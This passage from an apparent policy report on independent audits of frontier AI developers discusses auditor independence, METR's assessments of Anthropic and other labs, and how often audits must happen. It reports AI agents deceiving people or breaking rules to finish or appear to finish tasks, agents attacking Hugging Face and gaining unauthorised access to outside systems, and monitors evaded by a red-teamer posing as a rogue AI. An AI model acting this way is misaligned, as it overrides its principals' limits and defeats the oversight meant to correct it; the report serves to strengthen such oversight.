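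The two parts of the delay need different remedies. About four weeks passed between OpenAI's written record and its email, and a duty to report promptly would have removed most of that. The nearly eight weeks before the record were a failure of detection, as in the Hugging Face attack, and no reporting rule would have shortened them. An auditor sampling logs in July could easily have missed one run among billions. But an investigator could find out why the monitoring failed, whether anyone had noticed earlier, and how many similar cases the search missed.

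Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor with every power on the list may still go easy on a client that can replace it. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and also sold it consulting services. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites Andersen's fear of losing this lucrative client as an example of how an audit can lose its independence. It also describes an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, in which Pymetrics helped frame the auditors' questions.

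The best evidence on this problem comes from industrial pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain plants to have outside environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment that tested what happened when plants lost that control.

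Plants in the control group kept the old system. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. These more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings.

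Random assignment and central payment may not explain all of the improvement. The treatment group also had repeat measurements and, later, bonuses, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, because an auditor who invented a figure risked being caught.

This is also where the comparison with AI is weakest. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. An AI regulator could still have a second team repeat selected tests and reread the same logs. It could pay a bonus for accuracy only on questions with a clear answer, such as whether a safeguard was on.

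Central assignment also requires a pool of auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that letting companies choose and pay private auditors helps the supply grow quickly, though the hope of repeat business threatens the auditors' independence. Developers could still fund the audits through a levy while an official body appoints the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and audit firms. In other fields, getting more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client raises doubts about an auditor's independence. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that share because they have so few possible clients.

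METR raised about $71 million in donation commitments in the six months to August 2026, which reduces its need for developers' money. But it still needs their permission to see unreleased models, and a company annoyed by one report can offer less access for the next. A legal right of access would remove the pressure to please developers.

### Seeing trouble and failing to act

Independent government examiners saw some of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but failed to get them fixed in time. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day.

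The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had criticised its handling of interest-rate risk in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they finished. The review concluded that supervisors had underestimated the danger and, when they did find weaknesses, had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

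These examiners didn't depend on the bank for fees, and they had far more power than any AI auditor has now. Their problem was slow escalation, which Gujarat's reforms would not have solved. An AI audit law could set deadlines in advance. A serious finding still open after 30 days would go to the board, and one still open after 60 would bring a penalty unless a senior official explained in a signed statement why it shouldn't. Officials could still be too lenient, but it would be clear who was responsible.

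### Objections and replies

Critics worry that audits will become box-ticking. An auditor confirms that a company has a monitoring system, a safety committee and an incident plan, and the company learns to produce whatever is on the list. OpenAI had monitoring when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could have passed a checklist audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to have fixed goals but methods that change as AI does, and a separate body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This helps, but the more freedom auditors have to use their judgement, the more a company gains from finding a sympathetic one, so flexible standards are safest when the company doesn't choose its auditor.

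Developers have good reason to fear leaks, because an auditor that works with several of them holds secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, using monitored computers, and dividing the most sensitive material among different people. They rarely need to take the model weights off the premises. The remaining risk is a real drawback of auditing, although at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen anyway.

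The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plans by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" Apollo's project at OpenAI uses six people for four months. A similar project at each of ten developers every year would take roughly 240 months of work, or 20 people working full-time. Apollo is only one of OpenAI's four assessors and has a narrow set of questions, so a full audit might need several times as many. That is still a small number of people, but the developers want to hire them too and can pay them very well.

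Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and borrowing staff from accounting and security firms. AI could also do some of the reading, though the Hugging Face inquiry gives reason for caution. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said these analysis agents were "very credulous" and that the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed them. Ryan Greenblatt, another investigator, said the analysis agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

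Audits also can't stop a dangerous release by themselves. Supporters reply that a bad finding can alarm insurers, customers and the board well before a launch, and that an auditor inside the company may spot a dangerous model months earlier than an official who waits for an application. Both points are fair when a company sells access through its own servers, because it can still restrict or withdraw the model after a late finding, but they don't help if it publishes the weights before the auditors arrive.

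## What have outside assessments of whole companies found?

A handful of assessments by METR come closest so far to a company-wide audit, though none covers everything a full audit would. Every company assessed agreed to take part, and most of the assessments were of Anthropic. The assessments focus on the risks from AI agents that act against their developer and from AI that speeds up AI research.

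In a November progress report, METR (2025) announced a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of AI, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

### Four companies in one month

The first result came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The evidence dates from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company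 which non-public facts it could use, and then wrote the public report.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It measured means with four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

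To assess motive, METR collected incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving the people they worked for. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, puts the number at 44. The incidents came from system cards, METR's own tests and private reports by the companies. METR rated each by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permission and how hard it tried to hide this. On difficult tasks, agents routinely deceived people or broke rules to finish the job or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. The misbehavior seems to have been aimed more at completing tasks than at escaping anyone's control, so the motive is weaker than the word suggests.

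The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost at once. The best models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very difficult for them to repeat the researcher's success.

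METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going once the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's publications list up to 5 November doesn't include a second report.

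The attack on Hugging Face in July was early evidence for METR's findings about agents' behaviour and monitoring. It involved agents that broke rules to finish a task and monitoring of uneven quality, both of which METR had described. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this wasn't strictly a rogue deployment. METR's findings had been public for about seven weeks, but they didn't prevent the attack. One possible reason is that METR had tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, which made it harder for outsiders to press a particular one to improve.

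### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic began assessing itself in this way in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. For its review, METR (2025) saw the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

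The reports became regular in 2026. The third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for an overall risk report every three to six months, and in it the company says it will "work towards" comprehensive outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so the arrangement depends on trust.

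The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR replied that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, the argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously while people still did much of it.

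METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only the company's evidence to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned elsewhere, including from its own tests of the model. Also, no one had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Many readers would see that a reviewer agreed with Anthropic and miss that the company had failed to show the risk was very low.

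Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, and advised people to read the first. It had done the same in March with the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. This is a good convention, because a company that corrects its errors after seeing a draft review could otherwise appear never to have made them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists what METR could see that the public couldn't: an internal review, some results from monitoring for faster research, the survey questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the sabotage report.

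Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is much longer. Its analysis of misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Since February, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research and its rules on which dates a report covers and how it handles redactions. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two risk ratings that Anthropic raised. The rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The rating for existing types of chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content.

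METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR made minor changes that didn't alter any conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

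The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and drew on much more evidence. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written in August that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

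METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then accepted its overall rating. In the May review, METR said exactly which outside evidence had persuaded it, which is a reasonable defence against a charge of leniency. The dispute over the threshold is more serious than the shared rating of "low" makes it sound, because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it in time, and METR's review came almost four months after the date in question.

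### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based that November review on its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, its deepest investigation so far. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of its access to Anthropic. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, code statistics, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key people, with some sensitive topics off limits. The two employees who knew most about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D met with METR frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

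The main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that the rate was about twice the old one, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but Infobae notes that this number is also very uncertain. If it means 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped with their research and seldom made important contributions on its own, although there were signs that this would change soon.

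Some of the inside information was much less useful than it looked. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An auditor who relied only on the company's figures could have published a greatly exaggerated result.

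The internal models were much more informative. METR described Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but this argument fails once the internal models are included.

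The estimate has weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the obstacles several times as more detailed data arrived, and it wasn't confident in the latest version. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Even at the low end of the estimate, faster progress would make every audit go out of date sooner.

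### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and letting them publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

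A week later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or, generally, the models' architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the embedded team must keep its work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

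These are the best terms METR has described for any company-wide assessment, but other evaluators have weaker ones. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could block publication of an unwelcome review of one of its models' most dangerous abilities.

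Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in it and not depend on it financially. But one evaluator it chose, Faculty, is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which has a large joint project with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect; one difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

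It is too early to say how well the arrangement works. METR's publications up to 5 November include nothing from the embedded team. The November study began earlier and on different terms, so it isn't an example of the arrangement. OpenAI's project with four outside assessors is even newer. Before that project began, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. In October they reported finding a number of new vulnerabilities, which shows that outsiders could get past monitors at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic.

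### What a launch test would have missed

A test of one model at launch could not have produced the November result, because the speed of a company's research isn't a property of any one model, and the models that changed the estimate weren't for sale. Testing Haiku 5.5 before its release, for example, would have revealed nothing about Model 4.

Company-wide assessments can also cover how developers train and supervise their models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several disclosures Anthropic made in August. The company had let the grading of models in training affect their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide bad intentions there. It had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also run agents with access to sensitive resources without restricting or monitoring them. Tests of a finished model might not reveal any of this.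 Anthropic disclosed it all itself, so much of the credit belongs to regular reporting rather than to outside assessors.

But a company can learn about itself by preparing for an outside assessment. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

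METR didn't find the fourth incident itself, but its request for raw records led to the discovery. If METR had asked only for a summary, Anthropic might have sent just the three cases it already knew about. The request also led to a search more than 3,000 times as large as the first, which makes it more believable that there were no further incidents.

Tests of individual models are still necessary. METR relied on them, despite their weaknesses, to judge what agents could do in March. METR has also reported little from its company-wide work about whether customers could use a released model to hack a hospital or build a weapon, so an approver would still have to test for those dangers before launch.

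### What the companies could keep out

The companies had different rights in each assessment.

| Assessment | The company's rights | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Some supporting details |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Study of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
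| Embedded METR team, from October 2026 | Require redactions in narrow categories | Nothing published by 5 November |

The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness, because an assessor who sees more ends up with more confidential information in the draft. For the October review, METR read only one internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing, although it could have blocked publication. METR learned far more from the November study, but that study was much harder for anyone else to check.

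Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the November cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drove the acceleration could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR could say it had lost important evidence, but not what that evidence was, and it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

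The second reason is a good one for keeping the redacted evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from everyone, because a government official could read METR's full report, about 100 pages long, and keep it secret. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report. Somebody with no stake in Anthropic or METR could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

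The option to leave silently is harder to excuse in the four-company report. Any company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR wouldn't have announced the departure. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have a serious problem, and two of those three leave. Readers would see a problem at one company in eight, when the true figure was three in ten. Outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined METR's pilot and then left.

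The option also gave the companies leverage, even if none of them used it. METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers and that this affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the exercise, which was a pilot, might not have happened on stricter terms. The companies did give up the right to approve the final report, which METR's earlier agreements had often given them. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

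These pressures all push towards a more favourable report, so METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment deserves more confidence than its finding that such a deployment would not be very robust. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate the first finding, and every company had a chance to object to it. Missing evidence would matter most for the second.

METR takes no payment from the companies, so fees don't add to the pressure, though the companies do give it free use of their models for its evaluations and other research. It didn't charge OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

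The November study also wasn't a hard test of Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish unfavorable findings. Investors might well welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before, and this news came out weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the finding that its August report had understated the acceleration. A finding that Anthropic should stop using Model 4 would be much harder to accept, and no developer has yet had to decide whether to let METR publish one like that.

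## How often would the checks have to happen?

METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 came out on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4, so anyone who used the review to judge the company's current risk was relying on evidence about older models. Every scheduled audit has this problem, because the developer keeps building while the auditors work and after they leave.

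### Old evidence about new models

A scheduled check uses an earlier model as evidence about later ones. This is sound only if progress is gradual enough that the next model isn't very different from the last, and if the safeguards would still be adequate for a somewhat more capable model than the auditors saw. A developer whose safeguards are good enough for any model it is reasonably likely to train in the next six months can rely on a finding that is a few months old. If the safeguards are only just adequate for today's model, the same finding may already be wrong.

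Checks at release often depend on the same reasoning. Under the second version of its safety policy, Anthropic used tests to decide how securely to guard a model, but it had to run them only before release. A thief could have taken the model as soon as training ended, so until the tests were run, the company was relying on what it knew about the previous model. That was acceptable as long as each model was only a little more capable than the last.

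Progress isn't always that smooth. The research group Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found strong evidence that three of them had sped up. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though several other curves fit each measure about as well. An auditor who had examined only a company's last ordinary model would have had a poor idea of what its first reasoning model could do.

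### How much can change between findings?

The *review lag* is the time between the collection of evidence and the moment anyone can act on the finding. Suppose auditors collect evidence every T months, the review lag is L months, and some measure of capability doubles every d months. Just before a new finding appears, the latest one available rests on evidence that is T + L months old. Since then the measure can have grown by a factor of

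2^((T + L)/d)

METR's four-company report in spring 2026 had a lag of about two months. With that lag (L) and a doubling time (d) of four months, the measure would grow about 11-fold before the next finding under annual audits, 4-fold under half-yearly audits, and 2.4-fold under quarterly audits.

Four months is close to METR's own estimate of the doubling time for time horizons. In January 2026 METR put it at 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 6.5 months for models since 2019. In the November update, growth was still exponential on tasks a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

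| Interval between audits | Growth if d is 6.5 months | If d is 4.3 months | If d is 4 months | If d is 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 4.5 times | 9.6 times | 11 times | 128 times |
| Half-yearly | 2.4 times | 3.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Quarterly | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |

The last column shows roughly what would happen if METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed also applied to time horizons. The finding may not apply to every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The lower figure would make d about three months, and half-yearly audits would allow growth of about six times.

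The interval and the lag count equally in the formula, so cutting the lag from four months to one helps as much as moving from half-yearly to quarterly audits, and requires no extra audits. With a two-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the measure has already reached 1.4 times its level at the audit by the day the finding comes out, however often the auditors visit.

Lags vary a good deal. METR's review of the July models took 113 days from the date it covered, which at d = 4 raises the half-yearly figure from 4 times to 5.4 times. But METR published its 11-week study of Anthropic only a week after the work ended. METR could add new models to the study as they appeared, while for the review it had to judge a report about a fixed date. An auditor can also tell the company and the regulator about an urgent problem before writing the public report, which shortens the lag for the people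 who most need to act.

### What a doubling means

A model with four times the time horizon isn't four times as dangerous, partly because equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

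Growth in task length also depends on how reliable the model has to be. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The October rate was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, so by this standard the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique that uses OpenAI data, finds much slower growth for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. It argues that the gap between METR's trend and real work is widening.

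Both results can be right, since an agent may get better at occasionally finishing a long job without becoming dependable. Occasional success may be enough for someone attacking a network, because they can try again. An agent trying to sabotage its developer unnoticed might need to succeed the first time. Auditors worried about both threats would have to track more than one success rate.

Some abilities don't have a doubling time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. These gains are small, but no growth factor can describe a change from no progress to some, and a dangerous ability could appear in the same way.

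Risk also depends on safeguards and access. A much more capable model may be safer than its predecessor if the company monitors it more closely, and even a slight improvement may produce the first model that can complete the last step of an attack. The formula is therefore best used to judge how out of date the evidence is.

### How many reviews would there be?

Approval before release has no interval to choose, because the developers' launches set the timetable. The regulator has to worry about the number of launches instead. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year and each review takes 30 days:

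5 × 6 × 30 = 900 review-days a year

Dividing by 365 gives about 2.5, so two or three reviews would always be running.

Six releases a year per developer is a reasonable guess at the pace of early 2026. By early May, METR's time-horizon page had named eight models released that year by four developers: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview; GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro; and Grok 4.3. At that rate, the four would average just under six releases each per year. METR warns that its coverage is incomplete, so the true number was probably higher.

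Anthropic alone released more than six. By early November it had also released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, for a total of nine, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one. A rule might not cover a small model like Haiku. But if all five developers released nine covered models each, there would be 1,350 review-days a year, or an average of almost four reviews under way at any time.

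The length of a review matters even more. If each review took two weeks, about as long as METR had with Opus 5.5, 30 releases a year would require 420 days of review, or roughly one review under way at any time. If each took 11 weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic did, more than six would be under way at once.

Averages also don't show how often products would have to wait for review. If launches came at random and every 30-day review started immediately, more than three reviews would be in progress about 24% of the time, so an agency with three teams would often keep a finished product waiting. Launches probably bunch together more than they would at random, because developers respond to one another.

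Periodic audits would take about as much work as approval before release. Two 11-week audits a year at each of five developers would take 770 days in total, so about two audits would be running at any time. Annual audits would take half as much time and quarterly audits twice as much. With quarterly audits, the auditors would be at each company for 11 weeks out of every 13, which is almost permanently.

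Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked on the Anthropic study, and Bot Mutiny puts their combined time at about two and a half full-time staff. At that rate, auditing five developers twice a year would occupy only five or six people, though METR was investigating only one question.

### Choosing an interval

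Annual audits are frequent enough for judging governance, which changes slowly, but not for judging the models. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, an annual finding could describe a model with about a tenth of current models' time horizon.

Half-yearly checks are closest to what METR has managed so far. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two exercises, which began about six months apart. But the next half-yearly date after the July date in Anthropic's last report would be in January 2027, long after Model 3 and Model 4 had finished training. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up changed even faster. Mowshowitz notes that the Opus 5.5 system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more only six weeks before METR published its figure of 1.9.

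Quarterly checks fit the usual safety margin better than half-yearly ones. With a two-month lag, findings from quarterly checks are at most five months old, so safeguards with a six-month margin would cover the gap. Findings from half-yearly checks can be eight months old, which leaves two months uncovered. Quarterly checks cost more, so a sensible compromise would be to update the evidence about models every quarter and examine the rest of the company once a year, whatever minimum a statute sets. If progress got much faster, even quarterly checks would be too infrequent.

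### Filling the gaps

One remedy is to require an audit whenever a developer's best model scores twice as high as the last model auditors examined. If the score doubles every four months, this means three audits a year. If progress speeds up and the score doubles every two months, it means six, without a change to the rule. At that faster pace, with a two-month lag, the score could grow fourfold between findings, compared with sixteenfold under fixed half-yearly audits.

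This would require developers to measure every important internal model, and auditors to keep people free for work they can't schedule. Noisy measurements would also cause some false alarms. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. A false alarm would at worst cause an unnecessary audit, which would do much less harm than wrongly blocking a release.

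The trigger for a check should compare a new model's time horizon with an earlier model's instead of using a fixed number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in how long tasks take people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that affects all the models similarly barely changes the ratios between their time horizons.

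Incidents can also trigger a check, and they often point directly to the fault. But this kind of check happens only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed. It also takes weeks of work from the same few investigators, who may have to postpone a scheduled audit elsewhere.

Continuous monitoring suits faults that appear suddenly and are easy to recognise. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose automated checks on how a company's models respond to outside software and on whether their settings have drifted. These checks might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers much sooner. The monitor needs a permanent connection to the company's systems, which attackers could try to use, and someone must be available to respond to its alarms.

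People can continuously check things that are harder to automate. If five developers each hosted six evaluators, as Anthropic does, they would need 30 in total. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued for such access in the statement printed in ETV Bharat, saying that reviewers who see more get a clearer picture and are better placed to point out a problem.

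Wider safety margins need no extra auditors, but filters strict enough for a future model will block more of customers' harmless requests today, and tighter security slows the developer's own researchers. The margin must also grow with the interval between audits. Half-yearly audits call for safeguards that would work if the time horizon were about four times as long, and no one can test those safeguards directly against a model that doesn't exist yet. Testers can give today's model extra computing time or expert help, but they would be guessing how well this imitates its successor.

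Automated auditing could reduce both the interval and the lag. METR already used AI for much of its data analysis at Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could analyse material too sensitive for a company to show auditors directly. AI is less useful for deciding what to look for. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack were also too credulous. An automated auditor could rerun known tests every night for little more than the cost of computing, but people who can check its conclusions and invent new tests would still be scarce.

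## What do the laws now in force require?

As of 5 December 2026, California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and China's rules on generative AI are in force. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier developers, but neither imposes any duties until 1 January 2027, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

### California's two kinds of report

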